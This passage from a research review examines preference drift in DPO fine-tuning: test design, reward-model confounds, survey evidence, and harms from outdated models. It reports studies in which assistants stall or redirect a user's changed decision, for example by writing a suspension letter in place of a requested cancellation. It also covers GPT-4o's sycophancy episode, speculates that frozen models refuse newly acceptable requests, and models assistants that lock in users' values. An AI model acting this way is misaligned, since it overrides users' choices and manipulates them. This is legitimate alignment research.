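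| Random flips | New labels, with the same share reversed at random | Whether the harm comes from a consistent old preference or from contradictions in general |
| Shuffled dates | The drifted data, with the dates reassigned at random | Whether the gain depends on the dates |

Son and colleagues ran the no-drift comparison on UltraFeedback, and they trained on recent pairs only in their eight-feature simulation. They don't report the other three comparisons for any language model.

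If preferences change at step 81, the model trained only on new labels has 2,000 pairs to learn from, while the others have 10,000. It should still get as many training steps as the others, or a low score could mean that training stopped too early. This model serves as a point of comparison, since a developer who doesn't know the change point couldn't build it.

Suppose half of all pairs flip and the change comes at step 51, so that a quarter of the labels contradict the new preferences. In the random-flip comparison, the tester starts with labels that match the new preferences and reverses a random quarter of them, so 75% of labels still favour the current winner on every kind of pair. Under drift, all the labels on unchanged pairs favour the current winner, but only half of those on flipped pairs do. If the model can recognise the two kinds of pair, plain DPO should learn the unchanged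 ones well and end up undecided on the flipped ones. The comparison is useful only while fewer than half the labels contradict the new preferences, because above that, random reversal teaches the model the opposite of what people want.

Shuffling the dates tests whether age-weighting works for the reason its designers give. After a change at step 81, a discount factor of 0.95 gives the new labels about 65% of the weight. With shuffled dates, they get about 20% on average, the same as in plain DPO. If the age-weighted model still beats plain DPO, something else must be responsible. One possible cause is the drop in the average weight of a pair to about 0.2, which can act like a lower learning rate. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses a similar control when predicting when people will step in to correct a robot. It compares forecasts from a history of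 estimated values with forecasts from the same values in shuffled order, keeping everything else fixed.

### Tuning without the answer

Whoever chooses γ shouldn't know when preferences changed. One person can draw the change point at random and hide it from the person tuning γ, who then picks a value by testing on held-back recent pairs, as described earlier. The candidates should include γ = 1, so that the tuner can choose plain DPO. Window lengths and learning rates should be chosen the same way, or the method that got the most tuning will have an unfair advantage.

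This procedure has limited precision because holding back the last ten steps of a 10,000-pair dataset leaves only 1,000 pairs to tune on. Near 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so small differences in accuracy between values of γ mean little. If preferences changed at step 96, half of the held-back pairs would also have old labels, and the procedure would favour too high a γ. A fair test should include this case because it is realistic.

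### Scoring flipped and unchanged pairs separately

Suppose an outdated model ranks 80% of unchanged pairs correctly. It learned the old preferences equally well on the pairs that flipped, so it gets only 20% of those right. If 10% of test pairs flip, its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

An up-to-date model that gets 80% of both the changed and unchanged pairs right scores 80% overall. The other model's overall score differs by only 6 points, although the two models differ by 60 points on the changed pairs.

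| Share of test pairs that flip | Outdated model | Up-to-date model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 80% |
| 30% | 62% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 26% | 80% |

A score of 74% is also ambiguous, because a model that follows current preferences but learned them slightly less well could get 74% on both kinds of pair.

The simplest solution is to test on equal numbers of flipped and unchanged pairs and report accuracy on each group separately. Readers can then calculate the overall accuracy for any share of flipped pairs they consider realistic.

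Le and colleagues' net transfer score subtracts any loss on the original dataset from the gain on a new one. A drift test could likewise subtract the loss on unchanged pairs from the gain on flipped pairs, but the result can mislead because it weights the two groups equally, whatever their sizes. Suppose age-weighting raises accuracy by 20 points on flipped pairs and lowers it by 4 on unchanged ones. The combined score is +16, but if only 10% of pairs flip, overall accuracy falls by 1.6 points (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.6).

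### How many test pairs are enough?

For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±4.4 points for 500 pairs and ±2.2 for 2,000, the two test sizes that Son and colleagues used. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. Scoring flipped pairs separately makes small test sets a bigger problem. If 10% of 500 pairs flip, the score on flipped pairs is based on only 50 examples, and an accuracy of 20% has a margin of ±11 points.

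Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because many pairs are easy or hard for both. Suppose that out of 500 pairs, only the first model is right on 40 and only the second is right on 20. The first model leads by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±3 points. With a different set of 500 pairs for each model, the margin would be about ±6 points, and the same lead could easily be due to chance.

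These formulas assume independent pairs, but in the survey data, pairs from the same question overlap, so the tester should resample whole questions when estimating the error. The margins also leave out variation between training runs, which the tester can estimate only by repeating the training.

### Later dates and written answers

A test at time T measures only how well the model fits preferences at T. To measure durability, the tester can continue the drift after step 101 and score the same frozen model at, say, steps 111 and 151. For methods that keep learning, the winner can depend on when the test stops. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy simulated users, about three-quarters of whom gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds of training. It took PEARL until the fourth round to overtake the method that always picks the highest predicted rating, and in the tenth it led by 3.6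 points.

Human judges at later dates bring another difficulty, because their standards can rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They used only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from all causes, and it rose at a similar rate when they followed the same voters over time. (They identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people.)

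A frozen model's approval rating could therefore fall for reasons unrelated to the model. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include a given model, then subtracted it from that model's results. This cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A drift test could include fixed reference answers in every round for the same purpose. It should also report the unadjusted figure, since users who have come to expect more really are less satisfied.

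The tester also needs to judge answers that the models write, because DPO can improve a model's ranking of two answers while making both less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this for a small model trained on Anthropic's preference data. The lost probability goes to other answers, which could be better or worse than those two. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites a similar argument that developers should judge reward models partly by whether they help produce better-aligned language models.

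Each model should answer the same test prompts, and both the old and the new source of labels should score the answers. If an update raises only the new source's score, the model has probably moved towards the new preferences. If both scores rise, the model may just be writing better answers. A third reward model or a human panel should check a sample, because a model trained on ArmoRM's labels may have learned ArmoRM's mistakes. When the answers give practical advice, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* recommends also collecting ratings after people have acted on it.

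### Do two reward models differ only in taste?

When a test switches reward models to imitate a change in what people want, the two models may differ because one is worse at predicting human preferences. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models on the same pairs of answers, which people had also voted on. Depending on the subject, one model predicted the answer people preferred 72–88% of the time, and the other 57–71%.

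For coding questions, the accuracies were 74% and 57%. Two reward models with those accuracies must disagree on at least 17% of pairs, or about 47% if their errors are independent. If a tester used the weaker model for the old labels and the stronger one for the new, every disagreement would count as preference drift, even though the human votes hadn't changed. A language model that learned the new labels would then partly be learning more accurate labels.

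Other quirks in reward models can create false flips. *CHARM* (2025) found that reward models give unjustifiably high scores to answers from certain language models. UltraFeedback contains answers from many models, so two reward models could disagree because of which language model wrote an answer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that rewording answers without changing their meaning can reverse which one a reward model scores higher.

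Several checks would help:

- Swap the two sources, so that ArmoRM supplies the old labels and PairRM the new ones. If age-weighting helps about as much, better new labels probably don't explain the gain.
- Reword a sample of answers, and present each pair in both orders to any reward model that reads the two together. Drop the pairs whose labels change.
- Compare flip rates across the language models that wrote the answers.
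- Ask people to judge a sample of flipped pairs, to see whether the two labels reflect different tastes or one of them is just wrong.

The last check matters most because a reward model can be consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about people, who can consistently interpret "helpful" in a way the researcher didn't intend.

Even real differences in taste may be about style. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two responses in most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs take similar stances, so we may learn little about a change in values by relabelling those pairs.

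### How large and how orderly are real changes?

A flip share near 1 means that people have reversed almost every preference, which surveys suggest is extreme. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) collects 10,360 cases in which a survey asked the same question in the same country in an earlier and a later year. The most common answer changed in 31.8% of the cases where the distribution of answers had shifted noticeably, and in 8.5% of the stable cases. Together, these figures imply that it changed in about 26% of all cases.

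This isn't the same as a flip share, because two less popular answers can swap places while the most popular one stays on top. In Bangladesh, the share of people who thought army rule would be "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. Under the conversion from survey shares to pairs, only one of the six pairs of answers reversed, "fairly good" versus "fairly bad".

The Chatbot Arena votes support the same conclusion. In 2024, many more voters rejected both answers, but the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model showed no trend. Chen and colleagues estimate that this share changed by between −1.9 and +1.9 points over 7.4 months. The estimate combines many prompts, so reversals in opposite directions could cancel out. Tests based on preference pairs can also miss a decline in raters' opinion of both answers, because raters who have to pick a winner may still pick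 the same one.

Small flip shares are therefore probably more common, and they also make outdated preferences hardest to detect from overall accuracy. The largest published gains for NS-DPO came at high flip shares, which can still occur within a single topic. Suppose 5% of test pairs concern a recalled drug and all of them flip, while nothing else changes. The outdated model from the earlier example would still score 77% overall, despite being wrong on 80% of the questions about the drug.

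Real changes also cluster by date and topic, whereas the simulations assign time steps at random. With a change at step 81, every large topic therefore gets about a fifth of its labels from the new source. A real dataset might have no medical comparisons after a recall, in which case no training method could learn the new preference from its medical pairs. HorizonBench, by Li and colleagues, handles a related problem by recording when each preference last came up in conversation, which helps distinguish a preference the model was never shown from one it failed to update. A drift test could likewise record the date of the last training pair on each topic and assign some topics only early dates.

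Using countries in place of years makes change look too orderly. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) traced 40 countries through two decades of the World Values Survey, which repeats many of the same questions every few years. They initially classified ten countries as moving in a consistent direction, seven as possible reversals and four as stable. The data were too uncertain to classify the other 19. Moving in a straight line from American to German opinion therefore resembles, at most, the change in the ten countries that moved consistently.

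A tester could use real survey years instead. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that the survey has kept most of its questions consistent across seven waves since 1981. Saha and colleagues have released scripts to rebuild their paired data, so a tester could replace a simulated change from the United States to Germany with a real one from Canada in 1999 to Canada in 2022.

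The tester should score the language model before fine-tuning, because it may already be closer to the old opinions. When Saha and colleagues asked six models about a country without naming a year, the answers were closest to the newest survey in only 46–48% of cases. Naming the year improved the answers on 20–44% of items and worsened them on a similar share. This gives less reason to expect real dates in prompts to work better than simulated time steps, although none of these models had been fine-tuned on dated preferences.

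### What a simulation can establish

Simulation is useful because the tester knows what changed. They can change the labels in a dataset and keep every prompt and answer the same. With real votes, several things can change at once. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) reports that several automatic measures of music quality became less accurate at predicting listeners' votes in later months, but the music generators and the listeners' preferences may both have changed. Chen and colleagues estimated their trend in 28 ways and examined 56 changes to the website's code, but still couldn't tell whether voters had raised their standards or were looking more closely.

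Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy defend their sudden preference flips on these grounds, then repeat the test with gradual change. This order is sensible because the first test isolates the mechanism and the second checks whether that mechanism depends on an artificial switch.

Most of the objections above therefore don't affect the conclusions about mechanism. Plain DPO can learn outdated preferences when they supply most of the labels, and giving recent pairs more weight can correct this. The published evidence covers Llama 2, but the same result follows from the loss function for any model that fits its training labels closely. The size of the benefit is much less certain because it depends on the tester's choice of flip share, schedule and reward models. The simulations also can't show how often real preferences change enough to make age-weighting worthwhile.

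Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Son and colleagues' experiments using dated human preference pairs or a current frontier model. The nearest studies test something else. Daryani and colleagues asked four models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to predict national opinion. The models' answers tended to lag several years behind the latest survey and captured only part of the change in opinion, but the researchers didn't train the models on old and new preferences. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) tested preference models on pairs of later research papers. One model's score went from 80.9% to 80.4%, and another's from 83.4% to 81.4%. The later set had 904 pairs, so differences this small could be chance.

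A small test of preference drift need not be expensive, although *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) describes tracking drift as "a challenging and resource-intensive task". At 50 cents per rating, the price in the example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five judgements on each of 500 fixed pairs would cost $1,250 a round. Repeating the round each year would show on which pairs the majority preference had reversed.

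Five judgements are too few to reliably identify the preferred option in close pairs. If 60% of people prefer A and nothing changes, two independent panels of five will pick different winners 43% of the time. If 80% prefer A, they will differ 11% of the time. Before counting any reversals a year later as drift, the tester would therefore need to run two rounds in the same week to measure how many majorities reverse by chance.

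## What can go wrong when a model trained on old preferences stays in use?

The old model usually stays in use until its developer has measured a change in preferences. Meanwhile, it may follow outdated norms or safety rules, refuse requests that have become acceptable, or influence users to keep values they would otherwise have dropped. Researchers have observed the first harm, though mostly with outdated facts rather than norms or rules. The second is an inference from how these models learn. Researchers have studied the third through experiments on single conversations and mathematical models of whole populations.

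### Outdated answers and outdated refusals

Medicine offers clear examples of outdated answers because guideline committees date their recommendations. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a patient whose bladder or urinary-tract cancer has progressed after two kinds of treatment. A European guideline used to recommend the drug sacituzumab govitecan for such patients, but its 2025 edition removed the recommendation after the drug lost its US approval for this cancer. A model trained before this change could keep recommending the drug and cite studies that were good evidence at the time, which would make the outdated advice harder to spot.

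The easiest way to update a model without retraining it is to put current documents in its prompt. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested models with three kinds of prompt: the clinical topic alone, the topic with the old recommendation and its year, and all of that with supporting evidence from the new guideline. Its main analysis of failures covers models that were given the new evidence, so supplying current documents isn't always enough.

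These are failures of knowledge, since what doctors want from a drug hasn't changed. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) compares an old and a current recommendation only if both name the same disease, patients, stage and decision. This keeps the question fixed, but the change being tested is still not a change in preference. The comparable evidence for preferences comes from simulation, where plain DPO learned the old labels when they made up most of the data.

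If raters once preferred refusals on some topic, a frozen model would also keep refusing after the law or public opinion changed. For example, a model trained while a region banned cannabis might refuse to help a newly licensed shop write its price list. This prediction is based on reasoning rather than observation.

Ordinary tests of excessive refusal can't show whether a model refuses a request because it learned outdated preferences. They use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so a refusal may be a mistake in any year. A better test would use requests that became acceptable on a known date and compare models trained before and after that date.

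### Holding a user to an earlier decision

A user can also change her mind while the assistant keeps acting on its earlier understanding of what she wants. Yang (2026) tested six models for this in *When History Overrides Intent*. Each model spent ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then reversed course and asked for a letter, such as one offering Alex the job back.

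The models supplied the requested text in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 always did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 of 45 runs and otherwise mostly asked the executive to explain or reconsider. The history mattered, because five of the models fulfilled all 130 requests without it. When the models did write the text, 36% of the results contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology.

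In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses announced that decision, while 36 announced a pause or delay in going public and 45 contained no email.

Yang then asked 360 people to cancel a fictional investment with the help of a scripted assistant. When the assistant wrote the cancellation letter, 53 of 60 participants sent it. When it instead wrote a letter suspending the investment, without pointing out the difference, 45 of 60 sent that letter and 7 sent a cancellation. Eleven of the 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Participants rated this assistant as no more inclined to change their minds than the one that wrote the cancellation letter.

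The other 34 may have changed their minds, but it is hard to tell why. Even among people whose assistant complied, 43% said at the end that they favoured suspension.

The experiments show that an assistant can obstruct or redirect a change of plan, but not that outdated training causes this, because the old position came from the conversation. They also concern decisions, which people change more readily than values. The executive gave no reason for the reversal, so it could be sensible for the assistant to ask about it before writing an important letter.

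### A model of users following a moving target

In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a mathematical model of how personal assistants might slow changes in a population's values. It represents values as positions in space, and one dimension is enough to see how it works.

Let E be the position of the *environment*, meaning the values that would serve people best under current conditions. V is the position of a user's values, and M is the assistant's picture of them. At each step:

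1. The environment moves by v.
2. The user learns from experience and moves a fraction w of the way to E.
3. The assistant updates its picture, moving M a fraction λ of the way to V.
4. The assistant influences the user, pulling V a fraction α of the way to M.

Leaving out social influence and random exploration, which the full model includes, the changes are

change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

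If the environment keeps moving at the same speed, the user and the assistant eventually move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. The assistant's change per step must then equal v:

λ(V − M) = v, so V − M = v/λ

The user's change must also equal v. The pull towards the environment has to supply that movement and cancel the assistant's backward pull:

w(E − V) − α(v/λ) = v, so E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w

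With v = 0.01, w = 0.1, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.02, the assistant is 0.5 behind the user and the user is 1.1 behind the environment. Without the assistant, the user would be 0.1 behind the environment. The table varies λ and keeps the other values fixed. Its last column uses the paper's formula for how often people use the assistant, with the default sensitivity of 5.

| Assistant's update rate (λ) | Assistant behind user | User behind environment | Chance of using the assistant |
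|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 99.8% |
| No assistant | n/a | 0.10 | n/a |

Tomašev and colleagues reach the same expressions by measuring everything relative to the moving environment. They call α "alignment strength" but acknowledge that the term is unusual and that α is the strength of the assistant's influence. They prove that the total error always rises with α, so any fixed positive value adds error.

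They get that result because their assistant learns about the environment only from the user, and only after a delay, so its influence can only hold the user back. A real assistant might tell a user about a new norm before she hears of it elsewhere.

### What the simulations add

The simulations followed 1,000 pairs of users and assistants for 10,000 steps, with values on 60 dimensions. Users became worse adapted to the environment as α rose. After a sudden shift of 0.8, they also took longer to recover, especially when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. Faster updating greatly reduced the delay.

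These results agree with the derivation in direction but not necessarily in size. In the simulations, gradual change is a random walk, with each step in a random direction. The gap under constant change isn't a lower bound for a walk whose steps average out to zero, though the paper treats it as one. With the paper's default rates (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05) and steps of 0.002, constant change in one direction leaves the user 0.08 behind. A random walk leaves a typical gap of about 0.0085, again without social influence or exploration. The assistant doubles the gap under constant change and increases it by about a third under a random walk.

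Leaving out social influence matters less than one might expect. Tomašev and colleagues prove that social influence doesn't affect the population's average position when everyone faces the same environment. But when groups face different environments, strong social influence pulls them all towards a common average that may suit none of them.

### The trust trap

A user might be expected to abandon an assistant that keeps her out of step with the world. In the model, the chance that she uses it is

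exp(−γ(V − M)²)

where γ is her sensitivity to the gap between her values and the assistant's picture of them. The environment doesn't appear in the formula. If the user and the assistant fall behind together, they still agree with each other, so use stays high. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. In the table's second row, people use the assistant 95% of the time although they are three times as far behind as they would be without it.

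Flattery makes the trap worse. In the paper's model, a sycophancy index s reduces users' sensitivity from γ to γ(1 − s). In the first row of the table, an s of 0.8 would raise use from 29% to 78%, because users would notice less how outdated the assistant's picture of their preferences had become.

The first row also shows that α, oddly, doesn't fall in this model when people use the assistant less. If the assistant's influence were proportional to use, α would be 0.2 × 0.29, or about 0.057, and the user would be about 0.39 behind instead of 1.1. Much of the damage in that example therefore comes from an assistant that people mostly ignore.

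"Trap" is also too strong a word for what happens after a single shock, because an appendix proves that every displacement eventually dies away when all the rates are positive. Recovery can be very slow, though. With the values in the first row, users need about 300 steps to close 90% of the gap, compared with 23 without the assistant. The paper's clearest picture of a trapped population comes from a run of 150 steps with a shock at step 30. If that run used the default rates, the equations imply that the population with α = 0.5 was still recovering at the end, with about 37% of the gap left, compared with about 6% for α = 0.1.

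Users would never fully recover from a shock if λ were zero, as it would be for a frozen model with no memory of its users. The assistant's picture of their preferences would never change. With w at 0.1 and α at 0.2, users would close only a third of the gap, however long they waited. The proof of recovery doesn't cover this case, although it is the closest to a model that stays in use without updates. This case also depends most on the assumption that influence continues after people stop using the assistant.

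### Value lock-in across a society

Value lock-in has larger consequences if people's values also shape the environment, for example through laws and institutions. Tomašev and colleagues add a rate κ at which the environment moves towards the population's average. The speed of change then becomes

outside pressure / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

With κ at 0.05 and the other values from the first row, society changes at about 15% of the speed that outside pressure alone would produce, compared with about 67% without assistants. The paper calls this double stagnation because both the users and the environment slow down.

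Nobody has estimated α, λ or w for real users, so the model's numbers show how its parts interact and don't forecast anything. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI changed people's opinions, including one in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted views on policy. But those people moved towards the AI's position, whereas the assistant modelled here pulls users towards their own past preferences.

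The result also depends on treating the environment, E, as the right target. The paper scores people by how close they are to E, so anything that slows their movement towards it counts as a loss. If E moved towards cruelty, resistance to that change would also count as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and give the erosion of human rights protections as an example of a shift that older values might guard against.

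Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study another route to lock-in, one that involves retraining. A model learns what users believe and repeats it to them. They take this as independent confirmation, become more confident, and supply the next round of training data. In a mathematical version, false beliefs become permanent when

(number of users) × (model's trust in users) × (users' trust in the model) > 1

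With 100 users, trust levels above 0.1 on both sides are enough. The researchers also used a small language model to simulate 100 people, who stated opinions on four disputed topics and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own views. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

They then looked for signs of this in the WildChat conversations. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to fall faster after each of three model updates. Over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers controlled for differences between users, all six measures pointed to a loss after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage, and other changes over time could explain the results.

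These losses followed updates, so they can't be attributed to a frozen model. If the feedback loop is real, the previous model may have shaped some of the recent preferences used for retraining.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the problem.

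The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive response from users. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

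In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The small browser-extension study in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* suggests why that could help, since people's trust in an answer mostly fell after they had acted on it. Neither source shows that long-term ratings would have prevented the problem.

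The episode is an example of a widely used model following the wrong feedback, but it isn't a clear example of stale preferences. The ratings were recent, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that people in general liked flattery when they gave the ratings and changed their minds later. The problem was that the ratings measured immediate approval. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no figures separating their effects. It solved the immediate problem by going back to an older model.

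OpenAI says people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Its tests hadn't kept up with that change.

### The case for changing slowly

The rollback is also a reason to update models slowly. A developer who gives recent feedback little weight will be late to follow a real shift in preferences, but will also be less likely to follow a fad, a manipulation campaign or a batch of careless ratings.

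The update rule in the DeepMind model can show the trade-off. Suppose an assistant tracks a user whose values move by 0.01 per step, but each reading of those values contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Leave out any influence on the user. The assistant's average squared error is then

(v/λ)² + λ/(2 − λ)

The first part comes from the assistant adopting shifts late, and the second from it following noise. In the table, a fad is a shift that lasts ten steps and then reverses. The two middle columns show how much of a one-off shift the assistant has adopted when noise is left out of the calculation.

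| Update rate (λ) | Fad, at its end | Lasting change, after 100 steps | Typical error in tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 87% | 0.51 |
| 0.07 | 52% | 99.9% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.58 |

The best update rate for tracking preferences is about 0.07. If preferences changed a tenth as fast, the best rate would be about 0.016, so updates should be slower when preferences change more slowly.

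Tomašev and colleagues leave out this benefit of slow adjustment because their assistant reads the user's values without error. A higher λ therefore looks better in their model than it would with real feedback. They do say that, in practice, rapid adjustment could make a system swing back and forth.

This case supports slow updating but not strong influence. An assistant with a low λ and an α of zero would have an outdated picture of its user, but she would be free to change. Strong influence is easier to defend when the user has asked for it. In one of the public reports Yang collected, a programmer described telling an assistant not to write complete code because he wanted to learn the system's design himself. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and he was delighted.

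An assistant that updates slowly also responds to a fad and a lasting change in the same way during the first few steps. With a λ of 0.02, it would have made only 18% of the adjustment to a drug recall after ten steps, the same as for a passing fashion. Developers can handle a recall separately by training from a written policy. For a shift in public opinion with no obvious cause, they would have to decide whether it was legitimate and whether it would last, and a slower update rate only gives them more time to decide.
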